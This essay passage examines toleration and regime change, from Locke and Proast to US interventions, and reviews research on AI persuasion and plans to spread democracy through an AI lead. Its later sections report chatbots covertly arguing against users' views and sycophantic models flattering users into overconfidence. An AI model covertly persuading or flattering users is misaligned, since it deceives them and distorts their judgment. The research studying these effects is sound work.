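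The last cluster of impositions ended just as unipolarity began, which fits poorly with Mearsheimer's claim. Owen found that states impose regimes most often when they feel insecure and when ideological conflict across borders is intense. A ruler who fears a rival great power wants friends in charge of the smaller states nearby, and people who share his ideology are likely to be friendly. The counts of impositions don't directly test Mearsheimer's claim, since a world with fewer great powers might contain fewer impositions even if the remaining power imposed regimes more often.

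The two accounts can also be reconciled. In the earlier sum, the loss of a rival lowers *c*, the cost of suppressing a regime, because no powerful state will defend it. But it also lowers *g*, the gain, because the regime can no longer help a dangerous enemy. Mearsheimer emphasises the first effect and Owen the second. Whether a state with no rivals becomes more tolerant depends on which effect is larger, and on how much it wants to change other regimes for reasons other than security.

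### Whether liberalism was the cause

In the debate that Jervis and colleagues published, William Wohlforth points out that Mearsheimer examines only one ideology. The Soviet Union would probably have intervened too if it had won the Cold War and found foreigners eager to copy its institutions. France under the Revolution and Napoleon went on remaking its neighbours' institutions even as its own ideology changed from republican to monarchist, and while other great powers were fighting it. Jennifer Pitts adds that the United States after 1991 is the only case of what Mearsheimer describes. Mearsheimer accepts this, but thinks one case is still worth explaining.

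Christopher Layne thinks the American crusade to make the world liberal began in 1898, long before unipolarity. Mearsheimer answers that after the First World War the United States refused to join the League of Nations and brought its army home from Europe, which is hard to reconcile with a continuous crusade.

Pitts and Mearsheimer also disagree about the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Pitts suspects that oil, profits for well-connected companies and the wish for a popular war mattered more than democracy, and notes how little the US government did to prepare for democratic rule. Mearsheimer says there is hardly any evidence for these motives. He argues that Iraq was not threatening oil supplies, the oil companies were not asking for war, and George W. Bush was already popular when planning began. In his view, the government prepared so little because it expected democracy to follow easily once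 Saddam Hussein was gone.

Mearsheimer is probably right that Bush believed in democracy for Iraq. But by his own account, Bush also expected a democratic Iraq to give up terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. Democracy was partly a means to security, so the war cannot show that liberal ideals alone would have led to an invasion. Most other major interventions also had mixed aims.

| Target | What the United States did | Liberal or humanitarian aim | Other aims |
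|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | Drove its army out of Kuwait, left Saddam Hussein in power | Little | Oil, Kuwait's independence |
| Haiti, 1994 | Forced out a junta, restored the elected president | Democracy | Fewer refugees |
| Serbia, 1999 | Bombed it until it withdrew from Kosovo | Protecting Kosovo's Albanians | Regional stability, NATO's credibility |
| Afghanistan, 2001 | Overthrew the Taliban, backed an elected government | Democracy, mainly after the invasion | Defeating al-Qaeda |
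| Iraq, 2003 | Overthrew Saddam Hussein, organised elections | Democracy | Weapons, terrorism, perhaps oil |
| Libya, 2011 | Joined a bombing campaign that helped rebels win | Protecting civilians | Support for allies |

Humanitarian emergencies explain the interventions in Serbia and Libya better than a general plan to spread democracy. But they do not explain why the United States stayed out of other emergencies, such as the 1994 genocide in Rwanda. Wohlforth observes that human rights and democracy are often poor predictors of where the United States intervenes.

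### The autocracies it left alone

During these years the United States also supported several autocracies. It restored Kuwait's ruling family in 1991 and remained a close partner of Saudi Arabia. It kept its naval base in Bahrain when the monarchy there crushed mass protests in 2011. If a liberal state with no rival tried to convert every country it safely could, these states, which depended on American protection, should have been among the first.

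The treatment of nearly decent countries fits Rawls's principle slightly better. Tan says no real country fully qualifies as decent, but offers Jordan, Singapore, Malaysia, Kuwait and possibly Saudi Arabia as fairly close examples. The United States did not use force to make any of them liberal, while Saddam Hussein's Iraq and the Taliban's Afghanistan, which it did invade, were much closer to Rawls's outlaw states. But the countries on Tan's list were mostly friendly and useful to Washington, which gave it other reasons for restraint. Its restraint is therefore weak evidence of principle, as is Richelieu's treatment of the Huguenots.

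Fear still explains some cases of toleration. China and Russia had nuclear weapons throughout the period, so the United States could not have imposed a government on either without risking nuclear war. It tried to influence China through trade and diplomacy, a policy Mearsheimer counts as part of the liberal project. Unipolarity therefore gave the United States something like a free hand against weak states, but not a decisive advantage over every state.

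The liberal project has shrunk further since 2019, when Kushi and Toft's data end. American troops left Afghanistan in August 2021 and the Taliban returned to power. Donald Trump's 2025 National Security Strategy said the United States would not impose democratic change on countries with different traditions. In January 2026 American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and took him to New York to face drug charges. Trump talked about the country's oil and dealt with the vice-president as Maduro's successor instead of installing the opposition.

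Jack Snyder, another critic, expected the rise of China and the return of Russia as a rival to make American liberalism more cautious again. That may have happened, but voters and leaders had also grown tired of failed wars. The Venezuelan operation shows that a state can lose interest in spreading democracy without becoming more willing to leave weaker governments alone.

### Whether imposed governments became democratic

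Supporters of regime change often point to West Germany and Japan, which became stable democracies after American occupation. In *Forced to Be Free?*, Monten and Downes (2013) examined seventy twentieth-century cases in which a foreign state overthrew a government. They found that sponsoring elections and other democratic reforms was not enough to produce democracy. Democracy took hold in countries that were already richer and less divided and had some experience of representative government. Future targets are likely to be poor and divided, so Monten and Downes advise governments to expect less from regime change.

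They compared each target with similar countries where nobody had intervened. This matters because a state may intervene where democracy was already unlikely, and failure there would not show that intervention had done harm.

Peceny (2014), in *Article Review 26*, finds Monten and Downes's argument persuasive but thinks their choice of cases may have affected the result. They count only cases in which an intervener removed the leader. They leave out peace settlements, such as the one that ended the Bosnian war in 1995, and American pressure on allied governments, such as El Salvador's in the 1980s. Including those cases might make intervention look more successful. They also leave out failed attempts to overthrow a government, and including them would make it look less successful. In the simplest comparison, efforts to build democratic institutions were associated with more democracy, but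 the link became statistically weak when Monten and Downes compared only similar countries.

There is therefore strong evidence that removing a dictator does not by itself produce democracy, and somewhat weaker evidence that deliberate democracy-building makes no difference. Either finding gives a liberal state a practical reason for restraint, because an attempt that usually fails is less worth making. But this reason applies only as long as the state expects to fail. Bush's government knew that many earlier interventions had gone badly, and it still expected Iraq to be easy.

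### Proposals to spread democracy with a lead in AI

Some people in the AI industry hope their technology will do better. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, set out a plan in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). A coalition of democracies would gain a lead in powerful AI, perhaps only a temporary one, by developing it quickly and limiting its adversaries' access to advanced chips. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority and would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported its strategy for promoting democracy. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the contest and taking the same deal. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991". He also thought AI could help people in autocracies get around censorship and organise against their rulers.

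Amodei's plan relies more on incentives than on invasion, so the poor record of imposed regime change does not refute it. A government that adopts democracy to get better medicine may meet less nationalist resistance than one installed by a foreign army. But a country that refuses the offer still faces a coalition with overwhelming force. Rawls would object even to the incentives in some cases. He thought it unreasonable for liberal governments to pay decent societies to become more liberal, although private citizens could raise money for this. On his view, the coalition could put pressure on an outlaw state but should share the benefits of AI with Kazanistan without asking it to change.

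Amodei returned to the subject in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), giving more attention to how democracies might abuse AI themselves. He proposed that they use it for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries, and he ruled out domestic mass surveillance and propaganda. He still wanted democracies to have the advantage and supported using their intelligence services to weaken autocracies from within. He also hoped AI would eventually make autocracy as unworkable as industrialisation had made feudalism. His limits protect a democracy's own citizens much more clearly than they protect foreign regimes.

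The physicist Max Tegmark attacked the 2024 plan in *The hopium wars*, published the same month. He argued that a race to build AI that nobody knows how to control would end with neither side in charge. In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, Drexel (2026) supports competing with China but doubts that American values would spread simply because American technology was ahead. American engineers designed the internet to resist central control, but China, with help from American companies, turned it into a system of surveillance and censorship. Drexel thinks American AI may even weaken democracy at home, through deepfakes and targeted political manipulation. He wants the government to work out what democratic AI should look like and to pursue agreements with rivals where both sides have an interest.

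Threatened governments might also act before a rival gained such a lead. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider what would happen if China or another adversary expected the United States to use AI to threaten its survival, which they call "trampling". The adversary might start a war to prevent this, even if such a lead turned out to be impossible. This is Hobbes's problem of anticipation, applied to states. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States promise not to trample its rivals, and they look for ways to make the promise believable.

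Patell and Guest see two main difficulties with the promise. A penalty that would deter the United States from breaking its word today, such as a damaged reputation, might seem trivial once it had overwhelming power. Its intentions might also change, because a new government took office or because power changed the people who held it. Patell and Guest think the promise could still help if adversaries were unsure how large the American lead would be or how the United States would use it, since a little reassurance might then be enough to prevent a war. They suggest building respect for other countries' sovereignty into the instructions that govern AI systems, and changing the rules on who may authorise the use of those systems.

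A promise to respect a country's survival may not reassure its rulers, though. Amodei's plan would let China survive as a country but would aim to change how it is governed, and the Chinese Communist Party might regard that as trampling. Reassuring the party would mean promising to tolerate its rule, and a coalition formed to promote democracy would find that hard to do. The coalition's members also could not promise that their aims would stay the same. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly to make it a democracy, but in 2026 it removed Venezuela's president and worked with his deputy.

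## Locke's argument that force cannot produce belief, Proast's reply and AI persuasion

A coalition with a large lead in AI would have less reason to overthrow a foreign government if it could persuade the people living there to change it themselves. Toleration only contains a disagreement, whereas conversion ends it, because the stronger side no longer has anything to object to. Rulers have never had a reliable way to convert people, and the English philosopher John Locke, in *A Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689), turned this limit on their power into a reason for toleration. His argument runs roughly as follows:

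1. A religion can save only those who sincerely believe it.
2. What a ruler has and other people lack is the power to use force, such as fines, prison and torture.
3. Force cannot change what a person judges to be true. Only "light and evidence" can do that.
4. So force cannot save anyone's soul. It can only make people profess what they don't believe, which adds hypocrisy to their other sins.
5. So a ruler who coerces people for the good of their souls has chosen a means that cannot achieve his end.

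Lactantius had reasoned in much the same way, and Augustine had dropped the idea once he thought he had seen force work.

Locke thought a ruler may argue with people whose religious beliefs he considers mistaken, but wrote that "it is one thing to persuade, another to command." The power to persuade is "common to him with other men", so it gives him no special authority over their beliefs.

### Penalties that make people listen

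Jonas Proast, an Oxford chaplain, replied to Locke in *The Argument of the Letter Concerning Toleration, Briefly Consider'd and Answer'd* (1690). He agreed that only sincere belief saves and that only reasons and arguments can produce it, but he denied that this makes force useless. Most people, he thought, take their religion from their upbringing or from people they admire, and then refuse to hear anything against it. He argued that penalties can help "indirectly and at a distance", by making people listen to arguments that may then convince them. For example, a man might go to church to avoid a fine, hear a sermon he would otherwise have missed, and come to believe it as sincerely as anyone else.

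Proast wanted only moderate penalties. He wrote that burning and imprisoning people makes them hate the religion responsible and makes spectators sympathise with the victims. He would not say how severe the penalties should be, except that they should be enough to make ordinary people weigh the question carefully. He also admitted that anyone who refused to submit to lesser penalties "must at last fall under the stroke" of the sword.

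The French philosopher Blaise Pascal had already described how a person can acquire a belief indirectly. Nobody can simply decide to believe, but Pascal thought that going to Mass and mixing with believers would tend to produce faith (Jolley, 2017, *Why shouldn't we compel them to come in?*), and a government can make people do both.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (1988), in *Locke, Toleration and the Rationality of Persecution*, asked whether Locke's argument could dissuade a persecutor today, and judged it "inadequate and unconvincing". Penalties act on the will, and people can't believe at will, but they can choose what to read and whom to listen to, and those choices affect what they come to believe. On Waldron's reading, Locke asked only whether persecution is rational, so his case fails if persecution sometimes works. Waldron also complained that Locke considered persecution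 from the persecutor's side and neglected its victims.

I think Proast and Waldron are right about this. Locke needed force to be useless for producing belief, and it is only unreliable.

### What Locke had left

In the *Letter*, Locke had already argued that even if penalties could change minds, they would not save more souls, because people would then have to follow "the religion of the court". Rulers disagree about religion, and at most one of their religions is true, so if ten princes with ten different creeds all converted their subjects, at least nine countries would be in error.

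Proast replied that he was giving rulers the power to bring people to the true religion, not to their own. If a mistaken ruler used moderate penalties, his subjects would examine the question, discover his mistake and suffer only some "tolerable Inconveniences". Locke answered that every church is orthodox to itself. Mack explains in *Locke on Toleration* that a rule allowing rulers to enforce only the true religion will lead each of them to enforce his own. A ruler who is certain of his own creed can still accept this argument, because he can see that his neighbours, who are equally certain, will apply the same rule against people who share his faith.

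Locke also argued that subjects never gave rulers authority over belief, because no one can let someone else decide what he will believe. Proast thought subjects might sensibly authorise rulers only to make them think, which is in their interest because people are so prone to prejudice. Locke's view that nobody thinks the law should force a man to look after his health or his estate suggests a reply. Mack takes Locke to mean that a ruler may not step in without a person's agreement, even for that person's benefit.

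The dispute went on until Locke's death in 1704. Locke made his best practical point in *A third letter for toleration* (1692), where he compared Proast's theory with the penalties England actually imposed. They fell on Dissenters and stopped as soon as a Dissenter conformed, and nobody checked whether he had considered anything. Locke compared this to a doctor who assumes that his patients have recovered because they visit the apothecary's shop once or twice a week. A ruler who really wanted people to think about religion would also have to examine those who already attended his church.

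Several scholars deny that Locke's case ever depended on the futility of force. Stanton (2006), in *Locke and the Politics and Theology of Toleration*, points out that Locke's opponents already accepted that force cannot produce belief. Richard Baxter, a leading Puritan minister, granted that magistrates "cannot force men to Believe" and still wanted them to make people learn the Word of God. Locke had made the same concession in an early work that defended the ruler's right to impose uniformity. Stanton thinks Locke's real aim was to show that force is unnecessary, because God gave people enough reason to find their own way, and unlawful, because government exists only to protect their lives, liberty and property.

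Others defend the claim that force is futile but explain it differently. *Lockean toleration and the victim's perspective* argues that Locke's point was about how badly victims react to persecution, not about a division between will and understanding. Tate (2010), in *Locke, Rationality and Persecution*, rejects Waldron's view that Locke sided with the persecutors' interests. Tate also rejects Paul Bou-Habib's rival reading, in which Locke's main point was that force cannot give people the right intentions.

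Stanton's evidence about Locke's opponents is strong. But Proast, one of those opponents, treated the argument that force is useless as the foundation of the whole *Letter*, and Locke did give it a prominent place. The safest conclusion is that Locke used the argument without depending on it.

### What AI conversations can change

Locke and Proast both assumed that a ruler's arguments would be no more persuasive than anyone else's. Large experiments now suggest that the owner of a good AI system could have a real advantage in persuasion.

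Research on AI persuasion grew rapidly in 2024, when Costello and colleagues found that conversations with GPT-4 substantially reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) covers conversations between 76,977 British adults and 19 AI models on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model that argued for a set position, then rated their agreement again. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, opinion moved about 9 points in the average set-up and an estimated 16 in the most persuasive one. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than a point. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

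Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then compared AI with skilled people, using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped to choose the issues, prepared in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. AI lost its lead over coached debaters when it had to write messages as short as theirs and at the same speed. Its advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply in a short time.

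In the 2025 experiments, about 30% of the claims made by the most persuasive set-ups were rated inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. But telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and that listeners could hardly tell them apart. False claims, deliberate or not, therefore seem to make little difference to how persuasive a speaker is.

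People do respond to evidence, though. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, ran two experiments with 2,193 Americans to find out why AI conversations weaken conspiracy beliefs. The effect persisted when the researchers presented the conversation as a debate, replaced it with a single message, or told people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. It shrank substantially only when they told the AI to persuade without facts or arguments.

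Warnings may work better on other subjects. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots (2026)*, a chatbot raised support for a policy by about 13 points whether or not a label identified it as AI, but disclosing that it was meant to persuade reduced the effect.

### Getting people into the conversation

All these experiments paid people to sit through an argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied people who were using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built the chatbot, gave American voters four weeks to get used to it, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to different versions for another eight weeks. One version quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another behaved normally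 for the eight weeks, and then its users had one openly persuasive conversation.

The eight weeks of hints moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In an imaginary referendum on paying everyone $1,500 a month, these effects would shift the vote by about 1 and 21 percentage points respectively. Four in ten people assigned to the hints never received any. The whole group still rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it, so those who did receive hints noticed something unusual, at least on average.

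The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately, before it could fade. Among people who had an opening for a hint within a day of the final survey, the hints had an effect of about 0.1, still less than a third of the open conversation's effect.

Velez and colleagues conclude that the usual experiments overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a persuasive conversation. But a government could, for example by fining people who skipped a weekly talk with an official chatbot. Proast proposed almost exactly this, with much less persuasive preachers in place of the chatbot. The results suggest that the fine would matter as much as the chatbot. However, nobody in these experiments took part under threat, and people who did might resent it and stop listening, as Proast expected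 if the penalties were harsh.

### A few points on policy and a change of faith

In the 2026 comparison with human experts, 48% of the people who had opposed a position supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person. Changing sides can take much less than a conversion, since a move from 45 to 55 on a 100-point scale is enough. The issues were ordinary questions of British policy, on which many people have no firm view.

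The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the average effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

A persuader can repeat its conversations. Suppose that each one shifts opinion by 10 points and that 40% of any shift survives until the next month. With monthly conversations, the total shift would eventually vary between about 7 points just before each conversation and 17 points just after. These numbers are only a rough guide, since real effects fade more slowly after the first month and people may tire of the argument. But they suggest that an actor relying on conversation alone would have to keep talking to people to maintain the shift.

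There is less evidence about deeper convictions. Conspiracy theories can matter a great deal to the people who hold them, and the 2024 effects on them were large. But they are mostly claims about what happened, so facts can count against them in a way they cannot against a belief in the Trinity. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), 616 people talked aloud with an AI about the merits of feminism. Their opinions moved towards whichever side the AI took, but more when it argued for feminism.

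In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then argued for leniency if a rating was high and for strictness if it was low. High ratings fell by about half a point and low ones rose by about 1.3, and both changes were still present two weeks later. Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle even without persuasion. Teng and colleagues report checks that rule this out as the explanation, but the sample is small, and revising a judgement about a manager who promotes a relative is a much smaller change than adopting a new morality.

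None of these experiments tried to change anyone's religion. The closest evidence concerns what chatbots tell people who are already thinking of converting. In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith (2026)*, the model Grok 4.20 gave strongly encouraging or discouraging answers more than 20% of the time for every religion tested. Whether anyone acted on such answers is unknown.

Pascal's route to faith relied on company and habit, and Biberach's Protestants had families and neighbours who shared their church. A short conversation changes none of these. The evidence therefore suggests that AI can shift loosely held opinions for a while, and some firmer factual beliefs for longer. It does not yet suggest that AI could convert a religious minority or a hostile nation. However, a dominant actor might have decades to persuade people, far longer than the eight weeks of exposure in the longest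 of these experiments.

### Whether mass persuasion is a form of toleration

If AI persuasion became good enough to change deep convictions, the strength of Locke's reasons would depend on whether the persuader also used force to make people listen.

| Locke's reason | Persuasion without force | Penalties that make people listen |
|---|---|---|
| Force cannot change what people judge to be true | Does not apply | Fails |
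| Only sincere belief saves | No obstacle if converts are sincere | No obstacle if converts are sincere |
| Every ruler thinks his own religion true | Stands, as a warning that errors would spread too | Stands |
| Subjects never gave rulers authority over belief | Does not forbid arguing | Stands |
| People can find the truth for themselves, so force is unnecessary | Does not forbid arguing | Stands |

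The reasons that survive are mostly reasons against force, so they give little protection from a ruler who only talks. Locke let rulers argue as much as they liked, and he could allow this because a king's sermon had to compete with everyone else's. The point about rulers who each think themselves right becomes more important when one of them can convince almost everybody. If he is wrong, few people will remain to correct him, and the experiments give no reason to think that listeners would notice his false claims.

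Persuasion is compatible with toleration in principle. Roger Williams argued with the Quakers for three days and then left them alone. They could answer him, they knew what he wanted, and they could go home. If he had persuaded everyone in Newport this way, he still would not have suppressed anyone.

A dominant actor could meet the same conditions, but it could easily fail to. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies could decide which positions their models will argue for. An actor that used its own models to argue for a position and prevented others from making the opposing case would be suppressing beliefs in the ordinary sense, even if it never punished a believer. Hidden persuasion is harder to classify, because it forbids nothing but is designed so that people cannot decide whether to resist it. I would call it a way of evading toleration, because it aims at the same result as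 suppression and gives its targets no more say than suppression does.

The hardest case is open persuasion by an actor whose arguments are far more effective than anyone else's. One test, from *DeliberationBench (2026)*, is whether talking to an AI moves people's opinions in the same direction as deliberative polls, in which ordinary citizens discuss an issue at length. This could expose an AI that pushes people toward views they would not have reached through careful discussion. It would be less useful for religion, where no one can say which way careful discussion ought to lead.

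Easy persuasion might also protect the people it fails to convince. In the earlier calculation, an actor that faces no resistance would gain 10 from ending dissent and gives the dissenters' freedom a weight of 4, so it suppresses them. If it can first persuade four-fifths of them, suppressing the rest might gain it only 2, and it would leave them alone. But if the weight shrinks in proportion to the number of dissenters, it falls to 0.8, and the actor suppresses those who remain.

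## Doubt about one's own beliefs as a reason to tolerate

The stronger side could also be persuaded to tolerate. A ruler who comes to doubt that dissenters are wrong has less reason to suppress them, even if they can never retaliate. Several well-known defences of toleration start from fallibilism, the view that any of one's beliefs, including moral ones, may be mistaken. These defences require different things of the ruler, so an AI adviser that made him surer of his beliefs would weaken some of them more than others.

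### Four arguments from human error

Castellio, who protested when Geneva burned Servetus, argued that the authorities knew too little about the disputed doctrines to justify such severe punishment. Christians had argued for centuries about the Trinity, baptism and predestination, and he thought they would have stopped if Scripture settled these questions as plainly as it forbids murder. As far as he could tell, people used the word "heretic" for anyone who disagreed with them. He wrote in a reply to Calvin that "to kill a man is not to defend a doctrine" but simply to kill a man. Because his argument weighs a certain harm against a doubtful benefit, it works only for someone who is surer about morals than about theology, as Castellio was.

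Pierre Bayle, a French Protestant living in Rotterdam, published his *Commentaire philosophique* in 1686, a year after his brother died in a French prison. In it he attacked the way Augustine and others had used the words "compel them to come in". Bayle argued that someone who acts against his conscience does what he believes God forbids, and that this is a sin even if he is wrong about what God forbids. He concluded that God can ask people only to look for the truth sincerely and to follow what they find. Someone who does this and is still mistaken has the same duty to obey his conscience as someone who is right. Bayle compared him to a woman who sincerely mistakes an impostor for her husband and does no wrong in treating him as her husband.

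Bayle wrote that a state may send professors to refute a doctrine, but if they fail, it should leave the believers alone as long as they obey the ordinary laws. In his view, the falseness of a doctrine gives a ruler "not the least Right" to ill-treat those who hold it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pierre Bayle (1647–1706)*, scholars still dispute how much of a sceptic he was, but this argument only requires a ruler to accept that honest people get such things wrong, not to doubt his own creed. The argument is weak against a persecutor who sincerely believes that God commands him to persecute. His conscience seems to bind him to do it, and Bayle needs some further reason to stop him.

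In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued for toleration on the ground that rulers can be wrong. Someone who silences an opinion because he is sure it is false treats his certainty as absolute and decides the question for everyone else. Unlike Locke, Mill thought that force usually works, except against heretics too strong to persecute effectively. He counted at least twenty attempts at a Reformation before Luther's, all put down. A ruler who is mistaken may therefore suppress a truth for centuries.

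Mill's most striking example is Marcus Aurelius, the Roman emperor and Stoic philosopher, who had better grounds than almost any other ruler for trusting his judgement. He persecuted the Christians because he believed reverence for the old gods held society together. Mill says anyone who wants to punish opinions should refrain unless they think themselves wiser and better than Marcus Aurelius.

Mill himself raises the obvious objection that governments act on fallible beliefs all the time. They impose bad taxes and fight unjust wars, and nobody concludes that they should never tax or fight. He replies that we may act on an opinion when everyone has been free to refute it and nobody has, but that we may not assume it is true in order to prevent its refutation. Critics of a tax remain free to show that it was a mistake, but a government that bans a doctrine silences the people who could show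 that it was wrong to do so. This is a good answer for speech, but by itself it protects practices less, since a ruler could allow books in favour of a forbidden form of worship and still close the churches.

Rawls used "burdens of judgment" to mean the reasons people disagree even when none of them is stupid, selfish or careless. The evidence on hard questions is complicated and conflicting. People who agree on which considerations matter may still weigh them differently, partly because they have led different lives. Many of the concepts involved are vague. Both sides often have strong moral considerations in their favor, and no society has room for every value, so people have to choose among them.

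Someone who accepts what Rawls called the burdens of judgment can still believe that her religion is true, and Rawls denied that he was recommending scepticism. She gives up only the idea that everyone who rejects her religion must be foolish or wicked. Rawls thought she would then see that it is unreasonable to impose her religion by law, but this conclusion does not follow from the burdens alone. For example, a doctor may understand why loving parents refuse a blood transfusion for their child and still ask a court to overrule them.

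### How sure a ruler has to be

Suppose that suppressing a doctrine gains 1 if the doctrine is an error and loses 4 if it is true. A ruler who thinks it an error with probability *p* expects

*p* − 4(1 − *p*),

which is positive only when *p* is above 0.8. At 70% confidence he expects to lose 0.5, so he leaves the doctrine alone. If an adviser raises his confidence to 90%, he expects to gain 0.5, and he suppresses it. Nothing else about him has changed.

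This kind of restraint does not depend on the dissenters' strength. Here doubt pushes *g*, the gain from suppression in the earlier sum, below zero, so the ruler who is 70% confident would hold back even if resistance could not hurt him and he cared nothing for the dissenters' freedom.

Doubt can restrain even the ruler who is 90% sure the doctrine is an error, if he is able to wait. Suppose a few more years of open debate would show for certain who was right. He would then suppress the doctrine only if it was an error, which is worth 0.9 on average, compared with 0.5 for suppressing it now. Waiting is better as long as the delay itself loses him less than 0.4. Doubt gives a ruler with a lasting decisive advantage a better reason to be patient than one who may soon lose power, because he can count on having the choice later. But debate rarely settles religious questions, and the ruler may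 think he has nothing left to learn.

The result also depends heavily on the stakes. An inquisitor who believes that heresy sends people to hell might put the gain from suppressing a real heresy at 100. If the loss from suppressing a truth is still 4, he should suppress any doctrine he thinks has more than about a 4% chance of being heretical, so teaching him to doubt himself would do very little to make him tolerant.

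### When doubt does not lead to toleration

Someone who distrusts her moral judgement also has to distrust her judgement that persecution is wrong. The usual reply is that mistaken toleration is easier to undo than mistaken persecution, since a ruler can ban a church next year but cannot bring back the people he has executed. This is often true, but not always, since pagans could have stopped the growth of Christianity far more easily in 300 than in 390.

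A sceptic may also suppress dissent for the sake of order. Hobbes had little faith in private religious opinions and wanted the sovereign to decide which doctrines were safe to teach. Mill replies that the usefulness of a belief is as open to dispute as its truth, so a ruler who censors for the sake of order still claims to be infallible about what is useful. That is fair, but a ruler may have much better evidence about what causes riots than about whether the doctrine of the Trinity is true, and so may reach the 80% confidence he needs.

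People also tolerate views they are sure are false. Roger Williams was sure that Quaker theology was false, but he left the Quakers alone. Bayle's argument allows for this. Mill thought his did too, because he objected to deciding a question for others without letting them hear the other side, not to feeling sure of the answer. But if a person is certain and still holds back, something other than doubt is restraining her, such as respect for the people who disagree. This is encouraging for toleration, since a ruler who lost his doubts would not necessarily start persecuting.

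### Advisers that agree

AI researchers call a chatbot sycophantic if it flatters its users and agrees with them more than the facts justify. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, explain how such a chatbot can mislead even a rational person. It picks examples that fit what the user already believes, and the user treats them as a fair sample. Batista and Griffiths tested this with a puzzle in which people try to work out the rule behind some numbers. Someone who suspects that the rule is "rising even numbers", when it is really "any rising numbers", learns nothing from seeing 8, 10 and 12, which fit both rules, but feels surer. An ordinary chatbot had the same effect as one instructed to confirm the user's guess. Random sequences helped people more because they included numbers that fitted the true rule and broke the wrong one.

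The same thing could happen to the ruler in the example. Suppose there are three arguments on his side, each 1.6 times as likely to turn up if he is right as if he is wrong, and three equally strong arguments against him. Hearing all six leaves him 70% sure that he is right. If his adviser mentions only the three on his side, and he takes them for a fair sample, he ends up about 90% sure, even though every argument he heard may have been accurate. If he knows that his adviser is slanted, he can discount what he hears.

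Experiments have found effects in this direction, though not consistently. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, Americans discussed gun control with a chatbot that affirmed their views, one that questioned them, or one with no special instructions, while a control group chatted about cats and dogs. The later experiments added newer models and the topics of abortion, immigration and health care. Sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, mainly by presenting one-sided facts, while disagreeable ones made them less extreme and less certain. Participants thought the sycophantic chatbots were unbiased and the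 disagreeable ones highly biased.

*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports a different result in a study of 1,968 people who talked to GPT-4 about subjects such as housing and immigration. The model made people less confident in their views when instructed to weaken them, and the effect lasted up to 21 days. It failed to strengthen their views when instructed to do so. The two studies used different models and mostly different issues, so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

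Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested ordinary chatbots on a much wider range of choices. They gave 1,500 people tasks such as sharing money with a stranger, investing, and judging an economic policy. The chatbots raised 63% more arguments for a person's first inclination than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of 249 experts who predicted the result, 82% had expected the gap to widen. A chatbot instructed to make people confident in their first inclination did not noticeably narrow the gap, and it left people somewhat surer that they had been right from the start.

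Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that regular users expect some flattery and allow for it, so only an unusually sycophantic model misleads them. They note that ordinary models had no effect in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues. But they warn that flattery may do more harm where people's identities are involved, and religion is such a case.

Personal quarrels are closer to moral judgement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI. On a seven-point scale, those who talked to a sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more in the right than those who talked to a model that did not flatter them. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends. The study had no group without an AI, so part of the difference may come from the non-sycophantic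 model making people less sure they were right.

The effect does not seem to build up quickly. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks of conversations about personal problems. Users of a sycophantic AI felt more certain than users of a challenging one, but no more certain than users of a neutral one, and their intellectual humility did not change.

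### Advisers that argue back

An adviser that disagrees with people might help them keep doubting their own beliefs. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) asked 527 American Democrats and Republicans to argue about a political issue with an AI or to write an essay about it alone, and measured their political intolerance directly. People who defended their own side against the AI softened their position. Political intolerance fell after the AI conversations, but no more than after the essays, and the reduction was gone two weeks later. About 40% of the intolerance scores were already at the minimum before the task, which left limited room for improvement.

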